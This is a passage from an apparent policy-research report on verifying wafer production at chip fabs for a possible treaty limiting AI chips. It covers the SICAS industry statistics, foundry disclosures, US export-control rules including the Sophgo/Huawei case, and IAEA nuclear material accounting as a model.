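The one-kilogram limit is an eighth of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA uses as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. An eighth of the 323 wafers that would fill the hidden data center is about 40. If a country could start 40 exempt wafers every 90 days, it could still fill the data center in about two years, so the chips would have to count against the limit until they were destroyed. A rule like paragraph 38 would be stricter still, because engineering lots generally share machines and storage with ordinary production, so almost none would qualify.

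A third rule would keep engineering wafers in a separate account and require the fab to destroy them or keep them in a locked store, as with scrap. The main drawback would be the loss of useful chips. TrendForce cites a market estimate of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, which would make the model fab's engineering wafers worth $30 million a month. The real loss would be smaller, because the fab could not have sold many of them. Inspectors would also see unreleased designs when they confirmed that the fab had destroyed the right wafers.

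Customers need some working samples, so this rule would require an allowance. A limit of 200 chips per design would cover the 20 to 50 that Europractice's customers usually receive, and TSMC already bases its standard shuttle dates on fewer than 200 dies per reservation. A company that builds AI servers might need more for its tests. But an operator might register 50 slight variants of the same AI chip, which could release 10,000 chips. It would be safer to set one limit for all of a customer's AI designs and to record where the samples go.

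The fourth rule, licensing research lines individually, would suit separate sites such as pilot lines. A license could set the number of wafers, the permitted processes and the conditions for releasing chips. A line that can only make power electronics could have a simple license with few inspections. But the licensing authority would learn about research plans, and researchers might have to wait for permission to change their work. Licensing would not suit engineering lots in an ordinary fab. Engineers at the model fab start about two of these lots a day and may need to change a trial at short notice.

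A treaty could apply different rules to different wafers. Test wafers without circuits could carry a lifelong code and get occasional checks, and pilot lines could operate under licenses. In production fabs, the separate account with a small sample allowance seems best for prototype and trial wafers that contain AI chips. Risk production would stay in the main account. The inspector would have to assign wafers to these groups by examining what is on them, because an operator could call any lot an engineering lot.

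## The industry's shared wafer-start statistics, which ended in 2012

Rules about which wafers to count would have to work for competing companies as well as for a single fab. Chip makers once agreed on such rules themselves, and for about 17 years many of them reported their wafer starts under common definitions through Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), a program that published how many wafers its members could start and how many they did start.

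### Who ran it and who saw the numbers

SICAS began in 1994 with the support of five trade associations, from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. According to SICAS (2009), a press release from the program's Japanese branch, 27 major chip makers were members at the time. Representatives chosen from the members ran the program, and its secretariat was in the Netherlands. Membership was voluntary and open to any chip maker, including those outside the five associations. No association from mainland China sponsored the program, although a treaty on AI chips would probably need China's participation.

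Every quarter, each member sent its capacity and its actual wafer starts to an independent organisation that collected data for its region. A central organisation then combined the regional figures and published world totals. Only these collectors could see an individual company's numbers, and the other members saw the same totals as the public. Members reported for the whole company, so even the collectors would not have learned how many wafers a particular fab had started.

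Members left out wafers they had ordered from other chip makers, which prevented double counting. If a company ordered 1,000 wafers from a foundry that was a member, only the foundry reported them. If the foundry wasn't a member, nobody reported them.

### Starts, capacity and 200 mm equivalents

SICAS converted each quarter's starts into a weekly average and reported it in thousands of wafers. It defined capacity as the number of wafers members could start if their fabs ran 24 hours a day, every day of the year. Utilization was starts divided by capacity.

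The Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization* (2015), a series on American chip makers, defined capacity differently, as "sustainable maximum output". Suppose a fab could start 100 wafers a week in theory but could sustain only 90, and it started 81. Its utilization would be 81% if capacity meant the theoretical maximum, and 90% by the Federal Reserve's definition.

Members used wafers of several sizes, so SICAS, like the OECD, converted most of its figures to 200 mm equivalents. It counted each 300 mm wafer as 2.25 equivalents because of its larger area. For the second quarter of 2009, SICAS reported weekly 300 mm capacity as both 425,800 actual wafers and 958,100 equivalents. The model fab starts about 11,670 wafers a week, or 26,250 equivalents.

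Wafer equivalents measure silicon area, so they are a poor guide to the number of large chips. By the formula for dies per wafer, a 200 mm wafer would hold about 23 of the 814 mm² dies and a 300 mm wafer 63. The larger wafer holds 2.75 times as many dies on 2.25 times the area because a smaller wafer loses a larger share of its area at the edge.

SICAS also divided most of its data by the size of the smallest features on the chip. In 2009 the finest category was everything below 0.08 micrometres (80 nm). The categories did not separate product types, so a processor and a memory chip with equally fine features fell into the same category.

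### Two quarters compared

Semiconductor Digest (2006) and Semiconductor Digest (2007) reported these SICAS totals for integrated circuits, in 200 mm equivalents per week:

| | Second quarter 2006 | Third quarter 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,744,400 | 2,102,100 | +20.5% |
| Actual starts | 1,591,200 | 1,882,600 | +18.3% |
| Unused capacity | 153,200 | 219,500 | +43.3% |
| Utilization | 91.2% | 89.6% | −1.6 points |

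Members started far more wafers in 2007 than in 2006, but utilization fell because capacity grew even faster. Someone who saw only the utilization figures might have thought that production had declined.

The gap between capacity and production can be much larger. In the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, capacity was 1,995,000 wafer starts a week, but utilization was only 56.8%, so actual starts were about 1.13 million. An inspector who used capacity to estimate production would have been 76% too high. Utilization rose by 21 percentage points the next quarter, so the first-quarter rate would also have been unreliable for estimating second-quarter production.

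Anyone using these figures has to check the units, because the trade press often printed them wrongly. The text of the 2007 article gives capacity as "2102.1M" wafers a week, which reads as 2.1 billion, but its table is in thousands. The 2006 article leaves out the word "thousand", so capacity appears to be 1,744.4 wafers a week, less than a tenth of what the model fab starts. It also gives foundry capacity as "280.3%" instead of 280,300 wafers. Even the SICAS press release omits "thousand" from one of its totals.

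A more serious error is to mix two units. Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS* (2008) reported the weekly capacity of 300 mm fabs as 848,900 wafers in 200 mm equivalents, but their weekly starts as 361,200 actual 300 mm wafers. Dividing these starts by capacity gives 42.5%, though the reported utilization was 95.7%. Multiplying the starts by 2.25 converts them to 200 mm equivalents, and the resulting 812,700 matches the reported utilization. Comparing starts divided by capacity with the reported utilization is a quick way to find this kind of error, but it can't show whether both numbers are in thousands or millions.

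### Why the program ended

The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) published the last SICAS report, covering the fourth quarter of 2011, on 29 February 2012. According to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), the report included a notice that publication would stop from the first quarter of 2012 because of "significant changes in the SICAS program participation base in 2011".

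Three Taiwanese companies had left: the foundries TSMC and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and the memory maker Nanya. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) reported that they were missing from the membership list from the second quarter of 2011 and warned that most comparisons with earlier quarters were no longer valid.

TSMC's spokeswoman told EE Times that the company left the survey because it considered detailed capacity information, such as figures for each process node and type of technology, to be a trade secret. TSMC still disclosed its overall utilization. UMC's spokesman said that UMC left after TSMC because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey, leaving "a data pool of one". EE Times reported no reason for Nanya's departure.

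When the companies left, Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, speculated that TSMC and UMC no longer wanted so much detail published because they made up such a large part of the foundry business. The figures make this plausible. Industry Sourcing (2012) reported that TSMC's capacity grew by 17% in 2011, to 12.97 million 200 mm equivalent wafers a year, so its 2010 capacity was about 11.1 million, or 213,000 a week. Semiconductor Digest (2010) reported that SICAS put its members' total foundry capacity at 424,900 a week in the third quarter of 2010. If the two figures are comparable, TSMC accounted for about half of the published total, so competitors could have learned a good deal about TSMC from it.

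UMC's explanation is harder to take literally, because SICAS published only world totals, not figures for Taiwan. But if TSMC supplied half of the foundry total, its departure would have doubled each remaining foundry's share. Pooling hides a company's figure only when enough others of similar size contribute. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

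SICAS's coverage had already fallen before the Taiwanese companies left. McClean estimated that it covered 88% of the world's manufacturing capacity when the SIA first published it in the 1990s, 70% just before the departures, and 57% afterwards. By these estimates, coverage fell 18 percentage points before the companies left and another 13 when they did.

Intel and AMD withdrew from a different program, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which collects chip sales data. The news came out the day before the SIA's announcement, so the two events are easy to confuse. Both companies told EE Times that they no longer found participation in WSTS valuable. The SICAS notice mentioned only changes in SICAS's own membership. WSTS survived and had 50 member companies in June 2026, according to *WSTS 2026年春季半導体市場予測について* (2026), a statement from JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association.

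SICAS may also have given companies too little reason to stay. It published its statistics for everyone, so a company that left could still read them. SEMI now runs voluntary data programs that give participants the final report in exchange for their figures.

### Were the figures accurate?

The procedure SICAS published includes no audit, although SICAS described its statistics as reliable. The collectors added up the figures companies sent them. There is no sign that anyone visited a fab to compare the reported starts with the MES records or the wafers.

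The available evidence is indirect. *IC manufacturing utilization dropped in Q1* (Clarke and LaPedus, 2005) reports that in May 2005 John Lau, a bank analyst, found the latest fall in SICAS's foundry utilization, from 81.5% to 75.2%, consistent with what the large foundries had announced. This shows that the foundries did not give SICAS and their investors obviously different accounts, but since both accounts came from the same companies, their agreement can't show that either was true.

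Later calculations only partly match SICAS's figures. Jewell (2014), in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, divided the wafers that TSMC and UMC shipped by the capacity they reported. The result was 35% for the first quarter of 2009, when SICAS put foundry utilization at about 50%. For the second quarter of 2010, Jewell's figure was over 100%, while SICAS's was 98.9%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%* (2010). Both series show a deep slump and a full recovery. The gap in 2009 could have arisen without misreporting, because SICAS counted starts, Jewell counted shipments, and wafers shipped in one quarter often started in the one before. SICAS also included foundry work by other companies. Jewell warns that differences in definition and timing may distort his figures.

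SICAS sometimes revised its data. It first reported that capacity for integrated circuits grew by 5.0% in the second quarter of 2007, but by 2009 it had changed this to 5.3%. Such corrections are a good sign, since they suggest that somebody was checking for mistakes. But the 0.3-point change amounted to about 5,700 equivalents a week at the time, whereas 500 secret wafer starts a month at the model fab would add only about 260 equivalents a week.

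Even accurate totals would not have helped an inspector find those 500 wafers. If the operator had reported them, SICAS's figure for the third quarter of 2007 would have risen from 1,882,600 to about 1,882,900. The inspector could not have told from the lower figure that any wafers were missing.

The companies also had little to gain by lying to SICAS, because no law or treaty used their reports to limit their output. A limit on AI chips would create a strong motive to under-report. The program's record is therefore better evidence of whether companies can agree on definitions than of whether they would report honestly when they had a reason to lie.

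The SICAS definitions would also need more detail to be used for verification. The public description of SICAS has no rule for when a wafer counts as started or how to treat test wafers and engineering lots. Members may have had fuller instructions.

### Pooling when a few plants make the chips

A treaty could make reporting compulsory, which would prevent companies from leaving as TSMC did, but it would not solve the problem of secrecy. If Scher and colleagues are right that only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips, a published world total for that process would be close to TSMC's own figure, so pooling the data would conceal almost nothing. Combining the process with many others would protect TSMC's figure, but the total would then be too broad to show how many AI wafers anyone had made.

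An inspector would instead have to receive figures for each fab and keep them confidential. SICAS is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because competing companies trusted its collectors with their individual numbers for years. But the collectors received only company-wide totals, and TSMC eventually objected to supplying figures by node and technology. An inspector looking for AI chips would need at least that much detail.

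## What fabs report today to investors, statisticians and governments

TSMC left SICAS in 2011, but it still tells investors how many wafers it ships. Other foundries publish similar figures, data firms sell estimates of what each fab can make, and the US government requires some chip makers to report on their plants or customers. Nobody designed these reports to expose hidden production, and they differ in how detailed they are and who checks them:

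| Who reports | What | Smallest unit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries, to investors | Wafers shipped, utilization | Usually the whole company | Auditors, but only the financial accounts |
| Data firms, to subscribers | Estimated capacity | One fab | Analysts who compare sources |
| Companies with CHIPS Act subsidies, to the US government | Capacity, planned expansion in China | One fab | Officials, who can ask for records |
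| Samsung and SK Hynix, to the US government | Equipment for their fabs in China | One site | Licensing officials |
| Foundries that make advanced chips, to the US government | Certain customers and their orders | One customer | Officials, who rely partly on statements by designers and packagers |

The CHIPS Act is a US law of 2022 that subsidises chip plants.

### What foundries tell investors

TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) counts the wafers it shipped in the last quarter of 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, 黃 (2026), in *聯電本業獲利季增近25%！產能利用率衝92% 豪砸32億美元擴產*, reports the figures of UMC, and 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) those of SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China:

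| | TSMC, Q4 2025 | UMC, Q3 2026 | SMIC, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped or sold, as published | 3,961,000 | 1,212,000 | 3,033,700 |
| Unit | 300 mm equivalents | 300 mm equivalents | 200 mm equivalents |
| Converted to 300 mm equivalents | 3,961,000 | 1,212,000 | 1,348,300 |
| Utilization | – | 92% | 97.3% |

SMIC appears to ship two and a half times as many wafers as UMC, but in the same unit it ships only 11% more.

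TSMC's website lists its annual capacity as about 17 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers in 2024. The company shipped 12.91 million that year, or 76% of capacity. Rounding to the nearest million could make the capacity figure off by up to 500,000 wafers, or ten months of starts at the model fab.

UMC publishes more about its capacity. In the *Q2 2026 United Microelectronics Corp Earnings Call* (2026), UMC's finance chief told investors that the Singapore site would soon reach a capacity of 192,000 wafers of 300 mm a quarter. But an inspector would need the number of wafers the site actually started, and UMC's shipment figure covers the whole company.

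TSMC publishes each process node's share of wafer revenue, but not its wafer count. The 5 nm process, which makes most AI chips, supplied 33% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), and 28% in the third, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電財報／第3季 EPS 達29.43元優預期 美元營收與營益率雙超標* (2026). This drop does not necessarily mean that TSMC made far fewer 5 nm wafers, because its total revenue rose by 16.2% in the same period, to $46.72 billion. If wafers supplied the same part of total revenue in both quarters, 5 nm revenue fell by only about 1.4%.

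Even that small change is uncertain, because a published share of 28% could be anything from 27.5% to 28.5%. The rounding alone allows an error of up to 1.8% in 5 nm revenue, more than the 1% diversion in the earlier examples. An inspector would also have to guess the price of a wafer, which changes over time. UMC's shipments grew by 12.3% in 2025 while its dollar revenue grew by only 5.3%, according to UMC (2026).

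### Why utilization can exceed 100%

SMIC defines utilization as the wafers it finishes in a quarter divided by its estimated capacity for that quarter. A fab's capacity depends on what it makes, so the utilization figure depends partly on how SMIC estimates capacity.

Suppose printing machines limit the model fab's output, and the operator bases its stated capacity of 50,000 wafers a month on products with 80 mask layers. The machines can then print four million layers a month. If customers switch to simpler products with an average of 75 layers, the same machines can handle about 53,300 wafers a month, and utilization rises to 107%. A fab can also exceed its stated capacity by postponing maintenance or getting more work out of its machines than it expected. Jewell's calculated rate of over 100% for two foundries in 2010 could therefore be correct.

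The stated capacity can also fall. UMC told investors that maintenance had slightly reduced its available capacity in the first quarter of 2026, when its utilization was 79%. It expected capacity to recover in the next quarter (UMC, 2026). If the model fab finished 45,000 wafers in a month, it would be using 90% of its usual capacity. If it first deducted 2,000 wafers from capacity for maintenance, the same output would give a utilization of 94%. An inspector estimating production from utilization would need to know which capacity figure the company had used.

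### Why shipments are not starts

A wafer that leaves the model fab today started at least 90 days ago. So when the fab raised its starts to 60,000 a month in the earlier example, investors would have seen no change in shipments until the following quarter. Shipments also exclude scrapped wafers, and they rise when the company sells from inventory and fall when it adds to inventory.

SMIC's figures show how large the gap between related numbers can be. 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, gives its sales for the second quarter as well as the third, so we can compare the wafers SMIC sold with the wafers its utilization implies it finished. All figures are in 200 mm equivalents:

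| SMIC | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated monthly capacity | 1,096,500 | 1,116,800 |
| Three months at that capacity | 3,289,500 | 3,350,400 |
| Utilization | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Wafers finished, as implied | 3,082,300 | 3,259,900 |
| Wafers sold | 2,869,500 | 3,033,700 |
| Difference | 212,800 | 226,200 |

The third-quarter difference equals about 100,500 wafers of 300 mm, more than 300 times the 323 that would fill the hidden data center.

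The difference could have several innocent explanations. If the stated capacity is the figure at the end of the quarter, the true average was lower, because SMIC was expanding. Using the average of the two monthly figures for the third quarter would reduce the difference by about 30,000. SMIC may have stored finished wafers, although it would have had to do so in both quarters. It may count engineering wafers as finished but not as sold, or convert different products into equivalents in different ways. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so an inspector would need the records behind them to find out.

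### Who checks the investors' figures

The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed TSMC's published accounts for the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026). The review covers the balance sheet, income, changes in equity and cash flow, all of which are stated in money. A review is less thorough than an audit because it relies mainly on questioning management and comparing figures. Auditors test a chip maker's inventory at the end of the year, as described earlier, but their opinion on the accounts does not certify that the company shipped 15,022,000 wafers. SMIC published its third-quarter results without an audit.

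Securities law gives companies a reason to report honestly, because they can face penalties for misleading investors. But investors would lose little if a company secretly made chips for its government, so they might never ask about it.

Outside estimates provide a weak check. In June 2026, before UMC reported its second-quarter results, TrendForce (2026) passed on a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that the company's utilization was averaging about 85%. The report also described the Singapore fab as full, Xiamen as nearly full and Tainan as having room to spare. UMC (2026) announced exactly 85% the following month. However, the newspaper relied on unnamed industry sources, who may have heard the figure from UMC or inferred it from the company's forecasts. Also, one percentage point of UMC's utilization is about 13,000 wafers a quarter, so two sources can agree to the nearest point and still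 miss a large diversion.

### Estimates for every fab in the world

SEMI sells two databases of wafer fabs, World Fab Forecast and World Fab Watch, which the OECD considers the most comprehensive on the market. World Fab Watch gives the location, size, technology and planned expansion of more than 1,500 fabs, and SEMI updates it every quarter. The main alternative comes from TechInsights, which also takes chips apart to study how they work. One of its databases covers only fabs that use 300 mm wafers.

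The OECD built its Semiconductor Production Database from these commercial sources, then corrected and extended it using company accounts, interviews with experts and press reports. The database records the maximum a fab can process, so a fab that could process 50,000 wafers a month but started only 30,000 would appear at 50,000.

The database gives no margins of error. The OECD says they can't be calculated because much of the data consists of the suppliers' informed guesses, not direct observations. It also publishes only totals for countries and other large groups, because its agreements with the suppliers protect information about individual companies. A treaty inspector could buy the suppliers' figures for a particular fab, but these would still be estimates of its capacity.

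The suppliers disagree even about which processes a company runs. The OECD compared their lists for Samsung's foundry business with the one on Samsung's own website:

| Source | Logic processes listed, in nm |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only 3 nm and 28 nm appear on all three lists. Some of the differences may come from the lists' dates or from how companies name their processes, since a fab can sell an improved 10 nm process as 8 nm. But SEMI's list has no 5 nm process, the generation that matters most for AI chips. For GlobalFoundries, SEMI leaves out three processes that the company says it offers and includes two that the company does not mention.

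SEMI also assigns only one process to each fab, often the most advanced one the fab can run. TechInsights gives a range, with a rough share of capacity for each process. Suppose a fab can start 50,000 wafers a month but runs only 20,000 of them at 5 nm. A database that assigned the whole fab to 5 nm would overstate its 5 nm capacity by a factor of 2.5. The OECD warns that its data tend to overestimate advanced capacity for this reason.

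China's capacity is probably higher than estimated. The OECD notes that some companies have little incentive to be open about their technology, capacity and utilization while governments are worried about excess production. It also notes that data suppliers have sometimes added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press reported them. A hidden fab would be even less likely to appear in their data.

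The OECD counts 48 fabs that can make logic chips below 20 nm, excluding research and pilot lines. Shavit estimates that fewer than two dozen plants can make them at 14 nm or below. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the size limits differ and companies have built fabs since 2023. An agreement would have to list the plants by name.

According to the OECD, 96% of these 48 fabs make no other type of chip, such as memory or power electronics. That would simplify an inspector's work, but "advanced logic" includes both AI chips and phone processors. The average fab in this group can start 72,000 wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, or 32,000 in 300 mm equivalents, so the model fab is larger than average.

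The methods the OECD describes do not include counting wafers inside a fab. Its figures describe the industry as of September 2025 and are useful for deciding which plants to inspect and for noticing when a declared fab is much larger or smaller than its owner claims.

### Capacity limits under the CHIPS Act

The US government has a stronger reason to care about the capacity of particular fabs. A company that accepts a CHIPS Act subsidy must limit its expansion in "countries of concern", namely China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for ten years. For this limit, the Commerce Department measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per year, a blank-wafer plant's in wafers produced, and a packaging plant's in packages produced (15 CFR 231.117).

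The subsidy agreement records the capacity of each existing fab in a country of concern. For a fab that makes advanced chips, the company may not add cleanroom space, a production line or other physical space that raises this capacity by more than 5%. For older "legacy" chips, the limit is 10%. A company may build a new legacy plant only if at least 85% of the plant's output goes into products used in the country where it stands.

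The company must notify the Commerce Department before a significant transaction that would expand its capacity in one of these countries, even if it believes an exception applies. It must also keep records of the transaction, which the department can request. The department has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the rules. A company that goes ahead with a prohibited expansion may have to repay the entire subsidy.

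If this rule applied to the model fab, the agreement would record a capacity of 600,000 wafer starts a year. A 5% expansion would allow another 30,000, nearly a hundred times what the hidden data center needs. The limit also applies to space and production lines, so an increase that came only from running existing machines better would not count. These choices are reasonable for a rule meant to keep subsidised companies from building large factories in China, but they would be far too loose for a limit on AI chips.

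The rule, still in force in early 2026, shows that a government can write wafer starts into a binding agreement with a company and attach a large penalty. But it uses wafer starts to measure what a fab could make, so a company can comply without telling the department how many wafers it started. There is no public account of officials visiting a fab in China to test the capacity in an agreement.

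### Korean fabs in China

The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix both received CHIPS Act subsidies, so these limits apply to their Chinese plants. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, in a plant it bought from Intel. US export controls affect these plants more directly, because the plants depend on American machines and parts.

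In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, made the companies "validated end users" for this equipment. Suppliers could then ship approved items to the named sites without applying for a license each time. Companies in this program must agree to let US officials review their sites. These reviews can show whether a machine is where the company said it would be and what the company uses it for. That would help an inspector look for hidden machines, but it doesn't show how many wafers the declared machines process.

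BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end this status on 31 December. It said it intended to grant licenses for running the companies' existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the US government had approved annual licenses for 2026. The companies therefore need new approvals for 2027, and the government can use each renewal to ask for more information.

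This gives it leverage that SICAS never had, because a fab that loses its supply of spare parts will eventually have to stop. A treaty could likewise make equipment deliveries depend on a fab's cooperation with inspectors. The threat would be weaker against a fab that had a large stock of parts or could buy equipment domestically.

A ban on expansion would still need a definition of capacity. If a fab replaced a worn-out machine with a faster one, its capacity might rise even though the number of machines stayed the same. Licensing officials could refuse the faster machine, but the fab could also raise its capacity without their approval by improving its maintenance or scheduling.

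### Sophgo's order and Huawei's accelerator

All these reports concern fabs and equipment. In the best-known recent breach of chip controls, the problem was the customer.

Since September 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei without a license. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights had told TSMC, which informed the US government. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

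The US government responded by ordering TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or below to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024, according to Reuters. In January 2025 the government put Sophgo on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Reuters reported in April 2025, while the investigation was still unfinished, that TSMC itself might have to pay a penalty of a billion dollars or more. Export-control law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions.

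*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025) cites government officials who put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million that matched Sophgo's design.

The number of wafers needed depends on the die's size and yield. With the model fab's figures, two million dies would take about 32,000 wafers if every die worked, and three million would take about 97,000 if only 31 dies per wafer worked. TSMC shipped 12.91 million wafers in 2024, so the whole order would be between 0.25% and 0.75% of one year's shipments, too small to notice in the company's published total.

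### What a wafer count would have shown

A complete wafer account would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the accusation concerns who received the dies, not whether TSMC recorded them. If TSMC correctly recorded every wafer start, scrapped wafer and shipment for Sophgo, the difference between its records and an inspector's count would have been zero.

An account for each design would have shown more, listing tens of thousands of wafers carrying a large AI chip, with Sophgo as the customer. That might be enough under a treaty that limited the world's total production of AI chips, because the chips would count towards the limit whoever bought them. But if an agreement limited how many chips each country or company could have, the inspector would have attributed these dies to the wrong owner.

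To discover the real owner, the inspector would have had to follow the dies through packaging and ask Sophgo where they were. Sophgo would have had to show the inspector two million chips, or evidence of what had happened to them. Even a small random sample might have exposed the deception, since another company had most of the dies. Shavit proposes this chain of custody, which would have to continue after the chips left the packaging plant.

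TechInsights made the discovery by starting with a finished product and identifying the manufacturer of its die. An account for each design would make such discoveries more useful, because an inspector could compare the die with the registered designs and find the customer and the lots within days. But someone first has to obtain a suspicious chip. That was possible with Huawei's accelerators because Huawei sold them, but outsiders couldn't buy chips that a government kept in a secret data center.

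### What the foundry rule of January 2025 added

BIS published a new rule on 16 January 2025, largely to stop orders like Sophgo's, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. The rule tells foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm process or below is an AI chip for data centers, and therefore needs a license for export to many destinations. The customer or the foundry has to overcome that presumption. There are three main ways to do so:

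- a designer that BIS has approved or authorised can state that the chip falls outside the controls;
- the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- a packaging company that BIS has approved can confirm the same.

The rule lets companies estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the process. At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 333 mm² die would reach the limit, and the 814 mm² die would have about 73 billion transistors. The limit applies to the finished package, so a designer can't avoid it by splitting a large chip into several small dies and packaging them together. The rule involves the packaging company because the foundry may not know how many dies will go into a package.

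At first, designers based in Taiwan and many countries friendly to the United States received authorised status automatically. A foundry that relied on this status had to send BIS a quarterly report on its transactions with the designer, including a form with the results of its customer checks. As published, the rule ended the automatic status on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer had to apply for approval and would remain authorised for 180 days while BIS considered the application.

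Sophgo would have had difficulty placing its order under this rule. As a Chinese company, it would not have been an authorised designer, and a chip as large as the Ascend's would have exceeded the transistor limit. A front company in a friendly country might have found it easier. In January 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that TSMC had also cut ties with PowerAIR, a firm in Singapore, over concerns that its order was linked to Huawei.

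The US government learns from the reports who is ordering advanced chips, which no wafer balance shows. But the reports cover only some customers, and the foundry writes them. A foundry secretly making chips for its own government could leave that customer out, and BIS could not discover the missing wafers because it would have no count of starts, scrap and stock.

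## A nuclear fuel plant and a chip fab compared

Nuclear inspectors know what a plant received, shipped, discarded and held in stock, and BIS has no such count for chip fabs. But at a plant that makes reactor fuel, measurement error leaves a difference between recorded and measured stock at the end of the year, even if the operator keeps honest and complete records. Counting wafers avoids that problem but has several others that uranium accounting does not.

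### How a fuel plant keeps its account

The stock-taking methods described earlier come from a course taught partly at Exxon Nuclear's fuel plant in Richland, Washington. The plant used low-enriched uranium, in which less than 20% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to the course program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the uranium arrived in cylinders as uranium hexafluoride. The plant converted this to uranium dioxide powder, pressed the powder into pellets and baked them hard. It then sealed the pellets in metal rods and assembled the rods into bundles for a reactor.

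For accounting purposes, the IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to determine everything that enters or leaves, and to take stock when necessary. A simple division of a fuel plant might look like this:

| Area | Contents | How the operator accounts for them |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving store | Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride | Weighs each cylinder and samples its contents |
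| Processing | Powder, pellets, scrap and waste | Weighs containers and samples them for uranium content and enrichment |
| Rods and bundles | Sealed rods, finished bundles | Counts and identifies them, using the weights from when staff filled the rods |

The operator of a nuclear fuel plant measures flows and stocks at key measurement points, which include inputs, outputs, stores and waste discard points. A state may also ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. A fab could use the same arrangement for a step it wanted to keep private, and the inspector would count the wafers entering and leaving that step.

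About once a year, the operator of a nuclear fuel plant cleans out the equipment and takes inventory. Some uranium stays behind in pipes, filters and machines, and the operator mostly has to estimate this "hold-up" with models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. A fab has no equivalent, because a wafer comes out of a machine either whole or in pieces that someone can collect.

The operator's records go to a national authority, which sends the IAEA three main kinds of report. The inventory change report lists what entered and left each area, the physical inventory listing records what the stock-take found, and the material balance report combines the two. A fab could produce all three from its MES. Its inventory change report would list starts, shipments and scrap, and its physical inventory listing would be the list of lots saved at 02:00.

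Inspectors then independently weigh containers, measure the radiation from them and send samples to a laboratory. Suppose the operator's closing list shows 3,000 kg of uranium-235 and the books balance exactly. If measurements on a random sample of containers suggest that only 2,925 kg is present, the inspectors' balance will be 75 kg short. They must then decide whether measurement error could explain the gap or whether someone has removed uranium and left the records unchanged.

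An operator could also remove uranium and let the balance show the loss, hoping that inspectors will mistake it for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". Or the operator could hide the loss by exaggerating an entry that is hard to verify, such as waste discarded. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". A chip fab could hide missing wafers in the same way, by recording good wafers as scrap.

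### What MUF and σ(MUF) mean

MUF, or material unaccounted for, is the IAEA's name for the inventory difference. Its standard error, σ(MUF), shows how much MUF would typically vary through measurement error alone if no uranium were missing. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the manual for a program that simulates nuclear accounts, derives it from the errors in each term of the balance. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

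σ(MUF)² = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(additions) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing stock)

Consider a plant that processes 300 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment, which contains 12,000 kg of uranium-235. Suppose it measures its yearly receipts and shipments with an error of 0.2% each, or 24 kg. It holds 3,000 kg of uranium-235 at each stock-take, with an error of 0.3%, or 9 kg. Then

σ(MUF) = √(9² + 24² + 24² + 9²) ≈ 36 kg

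The formula needs adjusting because some errors are random and others are systematic. Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, which vary each time, but not systematic errors, which stay the same. If the scale for incoming cylinders always read 0.1% too high, it would add 12 kg to MUF every year. A systematic error in both stock-takes affects MUF less, because the balance subtracts one stock from the other. If the two stocks are equal, the error cancels completely, so the 9 kg in the example has to be random error.

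The invented errors were chosen to match a standard value. The IAEA publishes the accuracy it expects from different kinds of plant when they close a balance:

| Type of plant | Expected standard error |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% |

At a throughput of 12,000 kg a year, 0.3% is 36 kg. These values date from the 1970s, and the IAEA considers them achievable in normal operation. The agency also estimates σ(MUF) for each plant and compares the result with the standard. According to ESARDA's *International Target Values* (2022), it can estimate the errors of particular measuring methods from more than 30 years of its own measurements, each paired with the value the state declared.

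### How large a loss the balance would reveal

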